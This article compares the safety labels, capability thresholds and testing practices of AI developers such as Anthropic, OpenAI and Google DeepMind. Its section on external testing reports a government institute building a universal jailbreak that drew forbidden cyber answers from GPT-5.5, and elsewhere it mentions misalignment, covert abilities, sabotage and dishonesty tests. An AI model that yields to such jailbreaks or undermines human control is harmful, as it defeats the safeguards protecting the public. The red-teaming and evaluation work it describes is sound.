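# Safety labels and evaluation tiers at AI developers, and how far they can be compared

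## What are AI safety labels, and what does comparing them require?

AI safety labels are names that AI developers attach to their models, to the protections around those models, or to the danger that remains with those protections in place. Examples include "ASL-3", "High", "Critical" and "Critical Capability Level". Each developer defines its own labels, tests its own models and assigns the labels itself. No outside body has defined the labels, so in that sense they are all informal.

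It makes little sense to rank OpenAI's "Critical" label against Anthropic's "ASL-3", because the first describes what a model can do and the second describes how a company guards one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated the model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant Claude models in May 2025. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and Anthropic (2026) explains that each level referred to a set of required safeguards, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

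OpenAI can still release a model it rates "Critical". In October 2026 it gave that rating to a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and released it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and Codex with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

### The basic terms

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

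Most frameworks use an if-then rule. The developer describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model will need stronger safeguards, and runs dangerous-capability tests to see whether a model has reached it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, had the model attempt some of the steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory-biology questions. Trials with novices like these measure uplift, which is how much the model increases someone's chance of causing harm compared with a baseline of the tools they would have had anyway.

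If the model reaches the threshold, a safeguard standard applies. This is a named package of protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The developer may then issue a risk rating, such as "low", which is an overall judgement of the danger left after the safeguards. It publishes the tests and the labels in a system card, the report released with the model.

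Not every framework has all these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so those companies have no threshold labels to compare.

### Four things a label can name

A safety label can describe what a model can do, how well its developer protects it, how much risk remains, or how thoroughly the developer tested it. Developers do not always make clear which of these they mean, and the same word can refer to more than one.

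Astra's "Critical" is a capability label, as are Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the DeepMind levels as those at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". These labels don't account for safeguards. If one company's model reaches such a level but is kept behind strict controls, while a rival's falls just short but anyone can download it, the first model gets the higher label even though the second may well do more harm.

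An AI Safety Level (ASL) refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and only colloquially to a model that merits them, as Anthropic (2023) explained in a footnote to the first version of its policy. People, including Anthropic, often use the colloquial sense when they speak of "an ASL-3 model". In another footnote, Anthropic noted that a model that started at ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 because defences against biological or cyber attack had improved, or because the dangerous information had become widely available by other routes. The model itself would not have changed, so the lower number would not mean lower ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps the primary usage, and its ASL Standards are technical and operational measures.

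Labels for remaining risk are the easiest to confuse with labels for capability because they use the same words. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to score its models twice in each risk category, before and after mitigations, on a single scale from Low to Critical, and to deploy only models that scored Medium or below after mitigation. One model could therefore be both "High" and "Medium" at the same time, and anyone who compared OpenAI's pre-mitigation "High" with another company's post-mitigation "Medium" might see a gap that did not exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, also distinguishes capability thresholds from what it calls residual risk thresholds. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Meta grades a model Moderate, High or Critical by what it could bring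 about in the proposed setting, such as closed deployment, limited release or open weights. Meta's "Critical" therefore covers a model together with its release plan, while OpenAI's covers the model alone.

The label "low" also needs careful reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) is low. The wider argument rests partly on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe. "Low" here is compatible with a model that is extremely capable at everything except covert action.

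Names for the depth of testing get the least attention. Microsoft uses "deeper capability assessment" for the testing that determines whether a model's risk is low, medium, high or critical. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations", which *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes as tests that raise an alert when a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level. An alert from a quick screen does not establish that the model has the capability. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If one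 developer raises an alert after a quick screen and another clears its model after months of laboratory work, the different results may be due entirely to the testing.

### Where the frameworks came from

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, first suggested responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish one. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous biological materials.

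Anthropic immediately acknowledged one weakness in the analogy with biosafety levels. The top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels concerned systems nobody had yet built, which the company called "building the airplane while flying it". A more serious weakness for comparison is that AI developers write their own safety levels, whereas individual laboratories do not write their own biosafety levels.

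OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023 with its four-step scale, covering cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. It described its thresholds as speculative. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, with Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research. Dragan and colleagues explain that each level marks the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. Within eight months, the industry had a set of tiered protections, a risk scale with two scores for each category, and a set of capability thresholds.

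Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among them, and METR counts four more signatories since. Each company promised to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments spread the practice of setting thresholds but let each company choose its own. The summary in Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* refers to risks "deemed by it" intolerable, where "it" is the company.

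At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Eighteen months later, *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still found that companies' thresholds were often only implicit in the responses they chose, with no measurable evidence of harm behind them. It also found that the field had few shared metrics for judging how well safeguards work.

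### Six conditions for a comparison

Sorting labels by kind prevents the most basic errors in comparing them, but two labels of the same kind can still mean different things. Two labels support the same conclusion only if six things match.

1. The harm described. Astra's label concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard is primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise.

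2. The baseline. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's biological help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares with what is available now, including models that anyone can download. As those tools improve, the same model can count as a large uplift by OpenAI's measure and a small one by Microsoft's.

3. The test. This means the tasks, and also the elicitation: the effort a developer puts into drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. Anthropic's 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model covered anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of its training bill. A developer who tests only the finished product may see less.

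4. The rule for deciding. For autonomous replication, Anthropic's 2023 policy had a numerical rule, a 50 percent aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. Most decisions rest on judgement. Where Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold, it applies the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach Critical, and moved to saying that it does after gathering more evidence. One label can therefore mean "we found it" and another "we could not rule it out".

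5. The protections that follow. At OpenAI, Critical calls for safeguards during development, and for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. At Google DeepMind, reaching a relevant Critical Capability Level leads to a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is manageable, before external launch.

6. Who checks. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, though its models at the time did not yet trigger the requirement. Outside review can also give a mixed answer: Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR questioned the method of a risk report and still affirmed that the risk was low.

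Astra's "Critical" and Claude's "ASL-3" already part company at the harm described, so nothing follows from them about whose model is more dangerous.

Which of the six a reader needs depends on the question. A reader who wants to know which of two models would help an attacker more needs the harm, the baseline, the test and the decision rule to match, but can ignore the protections. If the question is which model is safer to have on the market, the protections matter as much as anything else. Checking matters for both questions, because without it the reader has to take the developer's word for the rest.

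Labels that do not match can sometimes still be compared if the direction of the mismatch is known. If a model gives substantial uplift over everything available in 2026, it should give at least as much over the tools of 2021. Other things being equal, a developer that declares a threshold crossed against the 2026 baseline has therefore also shown it for the 2021 baseline, but not the reverse. Other things are seldom equal, however, because developers tend to differ on several of the six at once.

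### Ranks on different scales

"High" and "Critical" are positions on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Critical outranks High within OpenAI's framework, but this doesn't imply that the step between them is as large as the step from Medium to High was in the 2023 version, or that OpenAI's Critical outranks Microsoft's High. Similarly, the runner-up in one race may be faster than the winner of another.

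Two companies could agree on every fact about a model and still rank it differently, as the biological thresholds in METR's comparison show. Microsoft ranks a model as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. Under its April 2025 wording, OpenAI ranks a model as High if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. It keeps Critical for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting this wording.

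Google DeepMind uses "critical" as part of the name of its threshold, not as a rank above "high", so even the first level for CBRN uplift in its framework is a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic's numbers are ranks rather than measurements, and the company left ASL-4 and all higher levels largely undefined.

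Replacing the words in safety labels with a real measurement would not be enough to make them comparable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, covers an OpenAI proposal to base common capability limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

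## Do similar labels from different developers describe the same danger?

The published frameworks have much the same parts. Of the twelve that METR reviewed, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some protections for deployed models, and all but Naver's covered the security of model weights.

The totals hide some odd combinations. Magic, a developer of coding models, has thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment. Naver and NVIDIA have no thresholds, but Naver sets conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA sets conditions for halting development. The totals also don't show whether two companies with thresholds are guarding against the same danger. METR itself warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially.

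Whether similar labels describe the same danger depends partly on who the imagined attacker is, what baseline the company compares the model with, and whether the threshold is an ability or an outcome. A model crosses an ability threshold when it can do a specified thing, and an outcome threshold when it would increase harm by a specified amount. That increase also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves.

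Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. The latest edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) dates from April 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, and the company is now rewriting it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

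### Cyberattack

OpenAI defines its two cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither definition specifies an attacker or a baseline year.

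Google defines its only cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1, by an outcome. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't name an attacker here either, but a footnote defines the baseline for uplift as a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on well-defended companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3 percent, it adds $100 million a year. But if running the model costs more than hiring human hackers, criminals may not use it, and the added harm would be close to zero. OpenAI could call the model High in both cases because its ability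 is the same. Google would have to decide whether the added harm was severe, and its definition of the level doesn't include a dollar figure.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judge that OpenAI's High and Google's level describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets, but point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High without triggering Google's threshold. Outcome thresholds are also difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate how much harm would occur anyway. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

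A model might also reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the website GreaterWrong, called the High threshold vague and noted that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. Such a model could reach Google's level, because Google counts any kind of uplift. It is unclear whether it would reach High, because OpenAI gives automation as one example of removing bottlenecks but gives no others.

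The same commentary described the Critical threshold as extremely high. Google has no equivalent, because it has no cyber level above level 1, which a Critical model would probably have passed. A reader couldn't tell from Google's label alone whether a model was more like Astra or more like GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI assessed as High.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, but version 3.0 dropped the category, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers it. The company still restricts cyber use heavily. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models, including Claude Opus 5.5, block most cyber work, and security professionals must apply for fuller access. The missing threshold therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic's models are weak at hacking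 or that anyone can use them for it. But Anthropic has made no public commitment to act at a stated level of cyber ability, so it could relax these restrictions without breaking any commitment in its policy.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The closest match between any two companies' thresholds is in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's threshold for known ("non-novel") weapons concerns AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The help must enable them to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold concerns known biological or chemical threats and "novices", whom it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The two thresholds describe nearly the same attacker and the same kind of weapon, and both are defined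 by what the AI can do.

The thresholds still differ in some details. OpenAI's covers only creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also covers using it. OpenAI measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold. A model that helped a novice with most of the work of making a known agent, but not with dispersing it, could be rated High by OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

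Google's CBRN uplift level 1 matches less closely. It covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of reference scenarios, if the result is additional expected harm at severe scale. Because Google describes the attackers by their resources rather than their skill, they could include a trained virologist with little money, who is not a novice. Google also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI studies those but sets no threshold for them, and Anthropic's current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons.

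Google's new Tracked Capability Level for CBRN covers the same actors, but for attacks that could do significant rather than severe harm. Neither of the other companies has a comparable level. OpenAI's whole framework is aimed at severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But its High threshold refers only to "known biological or chemical threats", and some of those would kill far fewer people. Some models that OpenAI rates High might therefore reach only Google's tracked level.

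The definitions differ more for new weapons. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. It concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model would let this team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party tracker of company documents, links the threshold to the label CB-2.

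A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a sufficiently dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. A model that helps only world-leading specialists, and enables one of them to design something nobody could design before, would fit that definition but not Anthropic's, because the team would still have to recruit the specialist. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by carrying out the whole production cycle unaided, even for an already regulated threat. Anthropic has no threshold for such autonomy in biology, though the model would surely cross its threshold for known weapons. Google has only one CBRN level, which doesn't cover well-funded expert teams.

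OpenAI's 2021 baseline is closer than it looks to Google's, which is a world without generative AI. An attacker in 2021 had search engines, textbooks and early language models, but ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which include GPT-4, released that March. Any help GPT-4 could give an attacker therefore counts as uplift against OpenAI's and Google's baselines, but not against Anthropic's. This probably makes little difference for a threshold as demanding as replacing a world-leading specialist. It would matter more for a threshold about novices, who have more to gain from ordinary advice.

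### Automated AI research

In this domain, the three companies worry that AI will speed up their own research until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can manage them. This could happen without an attacker. All three compare the current pace of progress with the past pace, and also have a threshold for AI that does the researchers' work.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches double its previous rate, automated research is plausibly the cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year (three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency),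 it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it means the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling progress.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI and Anthropic measure progress somewhat differently, but a laboratory moving at three times its old speed could meet Anthropic's test for pace and fall well short of OpenAI's.

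Google splits the danger into two levels. A model reaches ML R&D acceleration level 1 when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up "substantially" from historical rates. Google gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches automation level 1 when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. These levels correspond fairly well to Anthropic's two tests, but a model that could replace the researchers at four times their cost would pass the corresponding Anthropic test and probably not Google's. Each company also compares models with its own staff, so one model might be able to do all the research at one laboratory but not at another.

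A revision Anthropic made in July 2026 covers the case where AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, for example because of a chip shortage. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross its threshold, even though the tools would be making a large difference, because there would be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue and not accelerate. A steady pace would not meet Google's or OpenAI's tests of speed either. Here the companies compare progress with its earlier pace, whereas in biology they estimate what would happen without the AI.

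OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, which a model reaches if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' 2024 baseline. Neither Anthropic nor Google has a matching level, though Anthropic accepts that an earlier threshold may be sensible. Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum would be easiest to agree on in this domain, because a minimum based on the rate of progress would already cover what all three companies have written.

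A few dangers fall outside the three domains. Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold for it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service. Google and Anthropic both have a level for models that might undermine human control or carry out sabotage, and OpenAI lists the ability to undermine safeguards as something to research.

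### Which labels match

In the table, "close" means the two thresholds describe mostly the same danger in mostly the same way. "Partial" means they cover the same danger but differ on the attacker, the baseline, the size of the effect or the type of threshold. "Absent" means at least one of the two companies has no such threshold.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic and Google |
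|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattack | None | High | Cyber uplift level 1 | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Autonomous cyberattack on well-defended systems | None | Critical | None | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Non-novel weapons | High | CBRN uplift level 1 | Close | Partial | Partial |
| CBRN attacks short of severe harm | None | None | CBRN tracked level | Absent | Absent | Absent |
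| New chemical or biological weapons | Novel weapons | Critical | None | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| AI as a research assistant | None | High | None | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Automated or greatly accelerated AI research | Automated R&D | Critical | ML R&D acceleration level 1 and automation level 1 | Partial | Partial | Close |

Only two of the 21 pairs are close. The shared word "critical" is also misleading, because in cyber and biology Google's Critical Capability Levels correspond to OpenAI's High level rather than its Critical level.

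Suppose three companies test the same model with equal skill and agree on all the results. The model can automatically find and exploit useful flaws in reasonably well-defended networks, but it adds little expected harm because it is expensive to run and defenders have equally good tools. It gives a novice far more help in making a known biological agent than the tools of 2021 did, but no help in dispersing it. Automation has sped up its developer's research to two and a half times the previous pace, and there are signs of further acceleration.

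Under OpenAI's definitions, this model is High in cyber and biology. It is also at least High in AI research if speeding up the work that much is equivalent to giving every researcher a good assistant, but it is not Critical because the pace has not reached five times that of 2024. Google would probably find that the model had reached one Critical Capability Level, for accelerating AI research. It would not reach those levels in cyber or biology because the added harm is not severe, though its help with biology might be enough for the tracked level. Anthropic would find that the model had crossed only the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has no threshold for the hacking, and its threshold for known weapons requires help with deployment.

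Although the labels all describe the same model, a reader who saw only the labels would think that OpenAI had the most dangerous model in cyber and biology, and that Anthropic and Google had the one that was transforming AI research. The reader can't correct for this by treating one company as strict and another as lax, because which company is stricter depends on the domain.

### Other developers

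METR's catalogue records the remaining companies' thresholds as of December 2025. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes. Its critical threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one of them, so the model is compared with everything else an attacker could use. One scenario is the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, either in a short time or for much less than the service costs on the black market. Meta therefore considers price, which OpenAI's cyber thresholds leave out. Meta has no separate threshold for automated AI research, which it treats as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities.

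Microsoft's Critical level for cyber partly resembles OpenAI's. Microsoft's level covers a model that enables a well-resourced expert to develop and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets. At OpenAI, a Critical model devises and carries out the attack itself when given only the goal, so a model that was an excellent assistant to expert hackers could be Critical at Microsoft and High at OpenAI. For AI research, Microsoft reserves Critical for a model that automates the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which is a stricter test on cost than Google's or Anthropic's.

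Amazon, like Google, uses the phrase "critical capability", but its thresholds describe particular attackers. In biology, the attacker is a non-expert who can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon with the model's help. In cyber, it is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking who can discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Magic is unusual in giving numbers. One of its examples of dangerous cyber ability is a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

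xAI uses benchmark scores, and these are the hardest to compare with anything else. To deploy a system, it requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The biology limit measures whether the model refuses and not what it knows. A model with expert knowledge of weapons and very reliable refusals would pass, while OpenAI would rate the same model High or Critical on its underlying ability. The limit is really a safeguard standard, even though METR counts it among the capability thresholds. For cyberattacks xAI had no such limit. It said that its models were still below the level of a human professional, and relied on its basic policy of refusing.

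NVIDIA uses risk categories based on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, rather than capability thresholds. Its list of frontier risks includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, which is not one of the catastrophic dangers that the other frameworks mostly cover.

None of the twelve frameworks in METR's catalogue comes from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese companies may still have thresholds, since the catalogue covers only the documents METR had identified by December 2025. But the most widely used comparison of frameworks includes no Chinese labels to compare with those of American companies.

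### Comparing a new model with existing AI

Amazon and Microsoft set their thresholds relative to existing tools. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", so as those tools improve, a new model has to do more to reach the threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold and Google's misuse levels have fixed baselines, which don't change when other developers' AI improves. But both companies can take rival models into account when they decide whether to release their own.

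Marginal risk is the extra danger that one model adds to what is already there. Google considers it when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing another model probably adds little danger if similarly capable public models have few protections. Google may also lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. In April 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

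A good argument for this is that if anyone can already download a model that helps with a certain attack, withholding an equally capable one prevents very little harm and deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems.

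The objection to judging a new model against those already available is that the accepted level of danger can rise without anyone choosing it. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10 percent more likely than the best available model does, and every developer considers that increase acceptable. After ten releases, an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start, though nobody approved an increase of that size. The reasoning can also become circular if one company releases a model because its rival did, and the rival then cites that release to justify its own next step.

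Anthropic has some rules against this. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from the industry as a whole. If it decides that the industry's risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and protections and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules should make a gradual rise in danger easier to see, but they don't prevent one, because the board and the trust can still approve the report.

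A fixed baseline avoids the creep but has its own drawback. As models improve, every leading model will eventually be far more helpful to a novice than the tools of 2021, and OpenAI's High label in biology will no longer distinguish between them. That drawback seems acceptable. The public can still learn from a label with a fixed baseline how far AI has come, and a company can make the marginal comparison separately when it decides on a release. With Amazon's or Microsoft's kind of baseline, a model could avoid the label simply because other dangerous models came out first.

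Google's framework already separates the two judgements in this way. In deciding whether to release a model, Google considers, among other things, whether a competitor's public model has reached the same capability level, as Google defines it. OpenAI's High rating in cyber doesn't show whether a model has reached Google's level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so Google would have to test the competitor's model itself.

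## Are the tests behind the labels comparable?

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons in nearly the same way, but each company uses its own tests to decide whether a model has crossed them. Each chooses the tasks, the version of the model, the computing budget and the score that counts as worrying. Two developers with identical definitions could therefore give the same model different labels.

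### What each kind of test can establish

Most testing starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Software can run and score them, so a developer can repeat them on every new version of a model. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, has 869 cybersecurity challenges. Benchmarks are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. If a model does much worse than human experts on problems an attacker would have to solve, it probably can't replace those experts, provided the testers drew out its full ability. A high score leaves the danger uncertain, as Anthropic found in biology. An attacker also needs materials and manual skill, which benchmarks don't measure.

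In expert probing, specialists work with the model on open-ended problems and follow up whatever looks interesting. They may find abilities that no benchmark covers, or judge the model less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model outperformed earlier GPT models on automated cyber tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Expert probing depends on who the experts are and how long they have, so it is difficult to repeat on a competitor's model.

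In a human uplift trial, researchers can randomly assign people to work with the model or with only ordinary tools such as internet search. If the groups then perform differently, that is good evidence that the model caused the difference. When a threshold is defined by how much a model helps novices, only this kind of test measures that directly. But trials are slow, and each result applies only to the participants, tasks and models tested. A trial in which novices write a plan, for example, doesn't test whether they could do the laboratory work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Anthropic ran a controlled trial for Claude 4 on acquiring biological weapons and planning their use. They add that such a trial may be much less valuable if outsiders can't examine its methods.

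A developer may run a long trial while an outsider runs only a quick benchmark, so outside evaluation is not a further tier above these. An outsider does add the judgement of somebody who doesn't sell the model, and can run the same test on several companies' models.

### What "red-teamed" and "externally tested" can mean

Developers use "red-teaming" for two different exercises. In one, experts try to find out what a model can do. In the other, they try to get past its safeguards.

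The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did the second kind of red-teaming on GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final set because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other external campaigns. A reader told only that a government institute had red-teamed GPT-5.5 might wrongly assume that the institute had confirmed the safeguards worked at launch.

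Safeguards can also distort tests of ability, because a model gets no credit for a task it can do but refuses. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier complaints that some developers report results only for models with safeguards switched on. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and AISI each received one version representative of the launch model and another that refused less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. AISI also had Sol's full reasoning, but not that of the older models it used for comparison, so OpenAI advises caution about comparing Sol with them on the basis of reasoning.

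The time available for testing also differs. McCaslin and colleagues note that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense pressure from release schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.

An outside evaluator may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the review was to check for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had disclosed the same terms in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

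Some of METR's evaluations don't involve the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past work and marks the reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement" and most others "partnership". METR takes no payment for any of this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. An evaluator working without the developer doesn't need approval to publish, but gets no private information about incidents or training. METR's reports on Sol and on DeepSeek's models therefore rest on different evidence, although both are outside evaluations.

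### One simulated attack, tested ten times

AISI has run models from several companies through the same simulated attack, which removes many of these differences. The test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and takes place on an imitation corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, which no one is defending.

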